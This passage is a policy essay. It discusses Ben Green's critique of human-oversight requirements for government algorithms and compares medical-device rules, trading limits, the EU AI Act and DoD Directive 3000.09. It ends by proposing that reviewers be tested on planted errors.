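In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. The policies can then make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who checks it, and the vendor can blame that person when the system fails. Green wants agencies to show evidence that the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review the plan before an agency adopts it.

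The American line between medical devices and advice is probably the most vulnerable to this criticism, because software is regulated less if a clinician can check its advice. In experiments, clinicians often failed to notice bad advice even when it came with an explanation. The trading rules are the least vulnerable, since they depend on automatic limits that work whether or not anyone is watching. The AI Act falls between them. It also requires makers to manage risks and test accuracy, but Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

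Directive 3000.09 requires more than its vague wording suggests. Before forces receive a weapon that needs senior review, the reviewing officials must verify that tests have shown that its controls and training support human judgement. That is close to the evidence Green wants. But most semi-autonomous weapons don't go through this review, and outsiders can't see the results. In 2023, the Pentagon would not discuss reviews of particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

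Green's proposal has drawbacks too. A hospital might delay a useful alert for a year while it tests the nurses who will receive it, and an army can't put the details of a secret weapon to a public vote. Oversight that catches a fifth of serious errors is still worth having if it requires few resources and nobody relies on it to catch the rest.

A narrower requirement would keep much of the benefit. An organisation would have to report how many planted errors its reviewers catch under realistic time pressure before it could count human review as a safeguard. If the ally in the clinic example had planted out-of-date records in an exercise, commanders with ninety seconds and no dates on their screens would probably have missed nearly all of them. The integrator could then have added the dates before anyone relied on the commanders' approval.
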